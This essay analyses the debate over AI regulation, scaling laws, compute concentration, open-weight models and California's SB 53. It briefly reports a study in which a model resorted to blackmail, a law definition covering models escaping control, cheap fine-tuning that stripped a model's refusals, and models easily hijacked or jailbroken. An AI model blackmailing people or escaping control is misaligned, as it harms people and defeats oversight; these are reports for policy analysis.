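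In August the government seemed to be moving in the opposite direction from Sacks's prediction. Benzinga noted that the White House had reportedly told the big AI companies that its planned tests would exempt open-weight models. Amodei described the reported plan differently, as including open-weight models once they came close to the frontier. But Sacks was predicting what would happen later, and another administration could easily remove the exemption.

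The history of FINRA gives him some support. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934, with the Securities and Exchange Commission in reserve. The commission's chairman said that government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the commission much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Frazier thinks some of this was justified, but he argues that a private body able to keep AI companies out of the market would need close public supervision, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

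But Frazier accepts that the risks of frontier AI are real, and he sees a role for government. He would have separate private bodies evaluate different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each under a federal agency that knows the field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, would set minimum standards. A federal agency would have to make or review any decision to block a model before it took effect, with fixed deadlines and a right to go to court. This is the most useful proposal from Amodei's opponents, because it keeps expert testing while limiting any single institution's power. It also provides some of the protections needed for Amodei's comparison with courts to hold.

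The hosts preferred less government involvement than that. Sacks wanted companies to coordinate through published papers, conferences and open standards, and thought existing liability law gave them reason to be careful. Chamath Palihapitiya, another host, added that outsiders can follow an open model's reasoning, whereas the public has to trust what closed companies say about how their models reason. Summify's 2026 summary of the episode also mentions the Motion Picture Association as a possible example to follow, since the film industry rates its own films without reporting to the government.

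Liability works best when the victim can identify who caused the harm and the defendant can afford to pay. In a pandemic, victims might not be able to identify who caused it, and the damages could exceed what the defendant could pay. The problem with the film model is that the major studios run the association. If Sacks is right that large AI companies would write the safety standards to suit themselves, removing the government wouldn't stop them.

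Palihapitiya warned that foreign investment in the United States would "go off of a cliff" under excessive rules, and compared them with China's crackdown on its technology companies, in which the government halted Ant Financial's share offering. Investors do flee such crackdowns, but because they fear a government that can act as it pleases, and published rules with a right of appeal are one protection against that. David Friedberg, the fourth host, argued that once AI could improve itself, companies would be able to leave for any country with chips, electricity and a network connection. Moving would be harder than he implies, because the data centers are so large and America controls chip exports.

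Sacks also argued that Anthropic had manufactured the fear behind the push for regulation. He cited a study in which one of its models resorted to blackmail, and said the company had used more than 200 prompts to get an alarming result. A contrived experiment can still show that a model is capable of blackmail, though not how often it would resort to it in ordinary use.

### Which objections apply to SB 53

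SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reports, but developers don't need permission to release a model. The objections about queues and lost months therefore hardly apply, and neither does most of the China argument. The fear of merged power applies only weakly, since an official who receives a report has much less to bargain with than one who can refuse a licence. An open-weight developer can publish its safety practices as easily as a closed one, but will find it harder to learn of incidents on other people's computers.

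Sacks wants companies to share technical details about safety where others can see and challenge them, and SB 53 requires them to share some of this. The remaining disagreement is whether companies would disclose enough voluntarily, especially when the facts were embarrassing.

Some objections do apply to SB 53. Anyone opposed to all new AI regulation will oppose it, and complying with it costs money, though it exempts smaller companies. Sacks's Trojan horse argument also applies, and Amodei strengthened it by asking, within a year of SB 53, for the stronger powers set out in his June essay. He may have been right to change his mind as the models improved, but someone who warned in 2025 that disclosure rules would lead to demands for licensing would have been right about Anthropic.

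SB 53 is therefore a better answer to Baker than to Sacks, who was arguing against an agency that would test and approve models. The law doesn't create such an agency, though Amodei now wants one.

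## Whether AI concentrates power, and whether open weights spread it

The only reason Amodei gave in August for thinking that AI concentrates power was "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". He didn't spell out those implications, and they are more mixed than he suggested. Each improvement in a model takes many times more compute than the last, so few companies can afford to lead. But for the same reason, a challenger can spend a fraction as much as the leader and get a model that is only a little worse.

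### The price of a better model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the next token, which is a word or part of one. Amodei was one of the co-authors. Their measure of error, the loss, is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. When they divided compute well between a larger model and more text, the loss L fell as a small power of the compute C:

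L ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Suppose a developer multiplies its compute by k to cut the loss by 10%. The new loss is k⁻⁰·⁰⁵ times the old one, so k⁻⁰·⁰⁵ must equal 0.9, and k is 0.9⁻²⁰, or about 8.2. A second 10% cut takes another 8.2 times as much compute. If the first model took $100 million of compute, the next would take about $820 million and the one after that about $6.8 billion, at constant chip prices. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

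A 10% cut in loss, from 2 to 1.8 in the units Kaplan's team used, takes a model from being about as unsure as someone choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens to being about as unsure as someone choosing among 6. That may be worth the money because errors add up over a long task. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will manage 61%. Nobody can work out such success rates from Kaplan's formula alone, though.

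By the same formula, a challenger with half the leader's compute has a loss about 3.5% higher than the leader's, and one with an eighth of the compute has a loss about 11% higher. For a lot of work, customers might not notice the difference.

Later research changed the recommended split of compute between model size and training text more than it changed the exponent. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With eight times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 4.6 times larger and train it on only 1.75 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 2.8 times each in this example. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier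 model, Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests and took much less compute to run and adapt.

Anyone could read that paper and save money, but the biggest spenders benefited most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that at large scales the compute saved by switching to Hoffmann's recipe grows as a power of the compute used.

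Later measurements have supported the exponent fairly well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the measurements since 2020 and finds values near 0.05 in nearly all the studies that fitted a simple power law. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a slightly different formula, which includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can get below. If there is such a minimum, each 10% cut in the total loss eventually takes more than eight times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ between settings, and treats a scaling law as a local pattern rather than a universal theorem.

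OpenAI also used its formula to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately, after fitting it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A company that can forecast the result of a run with so little compute takes less risk when it spends billions, and finds it easier to raise the money. This predictability probably matters as much for concentration as the exponent does.

Companies also have more ways to use compute than they did in 2020. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025) summarises a talk in which the economist Anton Korinek said that developers might run short of data, but could improve their models with synthetic data, better algorithms and more compute outside the training stage. For example, a company can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Two companies with identical models may therefore get different results if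 one has more chips.

### How a lead could grow

A company pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, and serving each additional customer costs little by comparison. If training costs $1 billion, a company with one million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover $10, so the larger company can charge less and still make a profit. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

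The cost of training frontier models has risen quickly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If costs rise faster than sales, the market can support fewer and fewer developers, but Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would rise faster.

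Sales have since grown sharply, and the leading companies have spent the money on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the company was reportedly raising its quarterly spending on compute from about $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Earnings from one model can keep paying for the next only as long as customers stay or investors are willing to cover the losses.

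The loop that Amodei described in January, in which AI helps to design its successor, could widen the gap further. If the leader's AI speeds up its research by 20%, and a rival's slightly older AI speeds up the rival's by 10%, then over a year the leader does 14.4 months' worth of work and the rival 13.2, so the lead grows by about five weeks. If the gains are 200% and 100%, the leader does three years' work and the rival two, so the lead grows by a year. Amodei's fear of concentration makes much more sense in the second case.

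Korinek and Vipra say this argument holds only if further progress doesn't get harder too fast. If every 10% cut in loss takes eight times the compute, progress does get harder, and AI researchers would have to find very large savings in compute just to keep the pace steady. They might find them, but the scaling laws alone give no reason to expect it, and Amodei offered Baker no other reason.

### Why rivals keep catching up

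Vipra and Korinek's first draft described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and the leading companies were charging barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk of concentration, but they now considered it a future risk.

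Market shares in generative AI have been less secure than they looked. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft took 69% of the world's spending on generative AI and Google took 7%, while Anthropic wasn't listed separately. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who predicted in 2023 that the leader's revenue would keep everyone else out would have been proved wrong within three years by Amodei's own company.

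But the newcomer raised many billions of dollars and now rents over a million chips. A market can change leaders often and still have room for only five or six companies. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on a single company winning, since a few companies that compete hard on price could have great political influence.

Catching up also takes far less compute than going first. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and gives it a score of 126 on an index that combines many tests of ability. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released almost three years later, took a little over a quarter of that compute and scored 148. xAI's Grok 4, released only six months before Kimi K2.5, scored 147 but may have taken 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The two scores are too close to say which model is better, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.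 Even if that estimate is several times too high, Moonshot got similar performance with a small fraction of the compute.

Some of the saving comes from better algorithms and data. A follower can also skip many failed experiments once the leader has shown what works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

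Distillation saves more, since a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers without seeing the stronger model's weights. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee noted that the White House's science director suspected Moonshot of running a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. In a joint report in November, the chairmen of that committee and of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said federal investigators had found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report also cites American security agencies, which accused six leading Chinese developers of this and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

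The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise distillation over good engineering. It isn't clear how much of Kimi's performance came from each. But if the chairmen are even partly right, a frontier company can't sell its model's answers without helping competitors to copy the model, and that makes a lead much harder to keep.

Distillation is limited because the follower needs a model to copy. A frontier company could stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research. Rivals could then no longer distill that model, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for its compute. If the research gains became large enough, some companies might accept that trade, and power would then be more concentrated than it appeared from the publicly available models.

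### How far open-weight models trail

On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI had estimated three months the previous autumn. Other tests give longer lags. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six or seven.

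The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably the better guide. An estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

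A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on another index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. If AI speeds up research, models will improve more in four months than they do now, so the difference in ability could grow even if the lag stayed the same.

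These comparisons mostly leave out models that the companies keep to themselves. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at hacking. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier company found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. So Mythos Preview gave Anthropic only a few months' advantage in that skill.

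How much power a company gains from a lead of a few months depends on what it can do in that time. A software company might win some customers and soon lose them again, while an attacker could break into a power grid in an afternoon. A lag of four to ten months gives weak support to Amodei's economic argument, because a company's lead is expensive and has to be constantly renewed. It gives more support to his worries about military power, since an army may need to be ahead only once.

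### Training, adapting and running a model

Amodei wrote that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". How true this is depends on how someone wants to use the model.

Training takes by far the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb in Kaplan's paper, running a model takes about two operations per parameter used for each token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 4.4 × 10¹³ operations. The compute spent on training would be enough for about 110 billion such answers, or a hundred a day for one person for about three million years.

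That person still needs enough memory to hold the entire model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 data-center chips. Almost nobody has that much memory at home, so most people who want to use a large open-weight model have to rent hardware or pay a company to run the model for them. People who want to use their own machine have to settle for a smaller model.

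A business is in a better position. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models for customer support, and Bot Mutiny reports that they handle about 80,000 conversations and summarise about 250,000 cases and calls a day. If each of these took 10,000 tokens on a model like the one above, the day's work would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which a few dozen H100s could do even at a twentieth of their top speed. OpenAI uses the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, so Airbnb can get what it wants from the model with far less compute than a leading AI company has.

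Adapting a model can be very cheap too. The House report describes a case in which an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut a Zhipu model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is alarming, but it also shows that a small organisation can change a large model's behaviour without the developer's permission.

Amodei's claim is wrong for ordinary work. A hospital that wants to summarise its records isn't worse off because Google has more chips. It can also keep using an open-weight model if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or closes down. Anthropic's customers couldn't do that in June, when the company switched off Fable 5 worldwide.

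Amodei's claim is much stronger where more AI labour brings more power. If two companies download the same model, one may have enough chips to run a thousand copies and the other a million. The second company can test more drugs, search more software for weaknesses, or write more political messages. It can also let each copy reason for longer. If the future economy depends mainly on large numbers of AI workers, open weights will do little to make it equal.

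Open weights also depend on someone with a lot of compute deciding to give a model away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta lost little by giving away its Llama models, because it earned its money from advertising and had started too far behind to sell them easily. A company's reasons can change, and although users can keep the models it has already given away, they can't make it give away the next one. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba likewise offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, though it gives away the weights of other Qwen models.

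### Who has the compute

Amodei was wrong to put the frontier companies first among the holders of compute, if holding it means owning it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. Google held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share was on chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

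The frontier companies rank higher by compute used. In September, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers, measured as the number of H100s that would do the same work.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
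| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centers |

The five companies' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. In May, Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide, so these companies were using roughly 40% to 50% of the total. Much of the remaining 50% to 60% went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, and businesses running open-weight models.

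The leading AI companies may come to hold a much larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and kept growing at those rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because funding would probably run out first. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leaders had most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if that spending more than doubled annually. Epoch AI doubted that this was possible unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The scaling laws could therefore concentrate compute quickly for a few years, until spending could no longer keep up.

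The leading AI companies' purchases already affect people who use other models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a 30% increase in the price of renting chips in 2026. A business that switches to an open-weight model to avoid them still has to bid against them for hardware, which is good evidence for Amodei's case.

But a chip owner can charge for its chips without controlling the model that runs on them. Several cloud companies can run the same open-weight model, and a customer who dislikes one of them can move to another without retraining anything. For example, Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through another, Together. Only Anthropic can decide whether Claude stays available and what it will refuse to do. When a customer moves from Claude to an open-weight model on rented chips, some of Anthropic's power passes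 to the chip owner, but a good part of it passes to the customer or disappears, so "simply shift" is too strong.

### What American companies gained from Chinese models

The joint House report covers American companies that have made this move. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says startups and large corporations are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. The main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading collection of open models. In the latest independent ranking they looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

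Downloads are a poor measure of use because people try many models they never adopt. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large businesses, though several executives were experimenting with them.

Part of the appeal of open-weight models is their price. Tunguz compared what developers charged in July and found that the cheapest open-weight model cost about 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But the median open-weight model cost only about 15% less, presumably because chips still cost money. Low prices also don't prove that power has spread, since Google is powerful even though its search engine is free.

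The terms on which these companies use the models are better evidence. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. Neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so no developer can raise the price of the copies they already have or switch them off. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing one built into a larger system might take six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Alternatives like these put a company in a much stronger position to negotiate with Anthropic or OpenAI. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp he was looking at open weights not only because of price but also to avoid depending on a developer that might launch a competing product.

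The chairmen worry about dependence on China. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The comparison is partly right, because although a downloaded model keeps working without its developer's help, it falls behind within months and its users will want the next version. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A developer can also influence what its model does on somebody else's computer. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

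According to the chairmen, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and cheap compute. If the Chinese government is paying for models that weaken the power of American companies, open weights are spreading power among businesses while making them depend on subsidies from a state that Amodei fears more than any AI company. This is a better argument for him than the one he gave Baker about chips. It also supports the chairmen's recommendation that somebody in America publish competitive open-weight models.

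Cursor offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. Its maker, Anysphere, built the product's main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognised it. This let Anysphere offer programmers an alternative to Claude without paying to train a large model from scratch, which is the sort of competition Baker hopes for. SpaceX, which has some of the world's largest AI data centers, then bought the company. The purchase fits Amodei's prediction that those with the most compute will gain power, though rich companies also buy successful startups in many industries without scaling laws.

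## Whom California's SB 53 covers and whom it spares

California decides which AI developers to regulate mainly by compute, which in Amodei's view concentrates power. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature wrote in the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025) that it wanted to track the risks of the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Amodei told Baker that Anthropic looks for something close to this in a law.

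### The two tiers

A developer is a "frontier developer" under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the model is far from the best. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, meaning further training to adapt the finished model.

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control. A small laboratory that belongs to a rich group therefore counts as large, while one that has only received investment from a rich company presumably doesn't.

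| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
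| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Nothing | Summaries of any assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Must tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Must not mislead about catastrophic risk | The same, and must not mislead about following its framework |
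| Whistleblowers | Must not silence or punish certain employees, and must tell them their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and a model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a company that used its chatbot to change millions of votes, or one that monopolized its market. SB 53 therefore does not directly address the economic and political concentration that Amodei described to Baker.

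The heaviest duty is the safety framework, in which a company has to explain how it decides which abilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it applies. It also has to explain how it reviews those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively itself, how it prevents theft of unreleased weights, and how it responds to incidents. But the state sets no standard for any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the approach "very light-touch".

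SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published commitments. A company that promises to test every model for biological risks breaks the law if it skips one, but it can remove the promise first and only has to publish the revised commitments and its reasons within 30 days.

Much of the information never reaches the public. Companies may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from California's public-records law.

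The whistleblower rules apply to both tiers but protect only the few employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that she can win only a court order and her lawyers' fees.

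Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group of protected workers, and the committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among those amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team if she reports lawbreaking. She could safely report that her employer had ignored its framework, but perhaps not that the framework was dangerously weak, since a weak framework is legal.

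### The companies that Amodei left out

Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain level of revenue or training cost, and gave $500 million as the level for SB 53. This is wrong for developers that have less than $500 million in revenue but train models above the compute threshold. They still have to publish the basic report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. Only developers below the compute threshold are completely exempt, whatever their revenue.

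The mistake matters little in practice. A developer could fit the basic report on one page, since the law requires only a web address, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The penalty clause also names only large frontier developers, and the law firm O'Melveny reads it that way too. A start-up that hid an incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general couldn't fine it under SB 53. He might be able to sue under another law, because SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

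Amodei's description would have been wrong in a different way a few weeks earlier, before the bill's final amendments. At that point, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the revenue threshold for large developers was $100 million and the maximum penalty was $10 million. The amendments raised the threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, and introduced the shorter report for smaller frontier developers.

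### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Converting the compute threshold into dollars helps show who might end up in the lower tier. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100 during training, and rents for $2 an hour.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

With 50,000 chips, the run would take about 58 days. The $140 million leaves out salaries, data and all the experiments before the final run.

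A start-up with $100 million in revenue would therefore have to spend more than a year's revenue on a single training run. Some investors will pay for that, but not for many companies at once, so the lower tier is probably close to empty. It should fill up over time. If better chips cut the price by three quarters, the same run would cost $35 million, and many more start-ups could afford it. They would then take on duties under SB 53 without being any closer to the frontier.

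### Three companies under the law

Under SB 53, a frontier company with $20 billion in revenue that spends about $700 million training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs a published framework that covers the model. It has to assess the model as the framework describes and publish a summary of the results, but it can publish the summary on the day of release, without waiting for state approval. If it secretly skips one of its own tests, it faces a penalty of at most $1 million for that violation, about 1/700 of what it spent on training.

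A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish its one-page report and post a notice about whistleblowers' rights. It doesn't have to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and if it does test, it can keep the results private as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about them. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the start-up has to report it, as the frontier company would. If the start-up's revenue passes $500 million in 2027, the full duties begin in 2028.

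The third company has $10 billion in revenue but no duties under SB 53, because revenue matters only for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. It trains no large models. Instead, it downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, much as Airbnb does with Qwen. Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train the Qwen3 model discussed earlier, so the company could add almost twenty times that amount and stay below the threshold.

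The answer is less clear if the original model was above the compute threshold. The definition of a frontier model counts compute from the original training run as well as from later changes, so the company's adapted version would be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is somebody who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and this company has used very little. It is probably still exempt, although the state could argue that the original run counts towards the company's total.

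This exemption helps anyone who wants businesses to switch to open-weight models, but it also covers people who adapt a model for bad purposes. Removing a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars, as in the Zhipu case, would use far less compute than the law's threshold.

### How well the lines find the frontier

SB 53 exempts companies that use little compute or have little revenue, whether or not their models trail the frontier. Meta is a challenger in some respects, but it has the same duties as OpenAI if it trains a model above the compute threshold. A very efficient developer can match a frontier model and have no duties under the law. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 is above California's threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which performs about as well, was trained with about a twentieth of the threshold amount.

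DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was also below the law's threshold when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined it. CAISI, the federal testing body, had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and to prompt into breaking their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. So the exemption spares challengers, as Amodei says, but some of them may need watching more than the companies the law covers.

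Developers also rarely publish their compute, so outsiders struggle to tell which ones are above the threshold, and the state mostly has to take their word for it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's list in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵, where the European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin, and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53 would apply to xAI and OpenAI. Yet before the law took effect, Anthropic, which made none of those three models, had announced how it would comply.

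Legislators wrote in the act that smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California might then need another law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions, taking into account how easily outsiders can check who qualifies. Only the legislature can make the change, because the late amendments removed a plan to let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation.

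### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047, Wiener's vetoed bill from the year before, used the same compute threshold but combined it with training cost instead of revenue. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the prices above, any model over the compute threshold would also have been over the cost threshold. But below about $1.44 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs less than $100 million. SB 1047 would not have covered the developer of such a model, while SB 53 keeps it in the lower tier, so the earlier bill was more lenient toward small companies in this one respect.

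It was stricter in nearly every other respect. It had no lower tier, so the invented start-up would have had the same duties as the frontier company. Before training, both would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down fully. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to pay for independent audits and report incidents within 72 hours. A new state board would have issued guidance and set the audit standards.

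SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a model of this kind. According to CSIS, the bill covered some models that cost at least $10 million to fine-tune, so the company that adapts open-weight models might have needed to keep track of what it spent on fine-tuning.

Under the bill, a developer whose model killed somebody or caused serious damage could have had to pay 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a $140 million training run, that is $14 million and then $42 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order or damages.

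Amodei told Baker that SB 1047's exemption threshold was "lower" than SB 53's and that Anthropic objected to this. The comparison is loose because SB 1047's threshold was based on the cost of training a model, while SB 53's is based on a company's annual revenue. He was right that SB 1047 would have put heavy duties on smaller companies. He didn't say when or how Anthropic had objected. In its 2025 endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic criticised SB 1047's technical mandates but didn't mention the size of its exemption. Anthropic may have objected during the negotiations over SB 1047, or Amodei may have been thinking of the $100 million revenue threshold in the earlier version of SB 53.

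In his veto message, Newsom raised nearly the opposite objection. He thought SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold and added a high revenue threshold. The biggest change was in how much the covered companies had to do.

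### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It approved of the bill's reliance on disclosure and its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. It also worried that without a law, companies might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. A disclosure requirement would prevent companies from gaining an advantage by ceasing to disclose.

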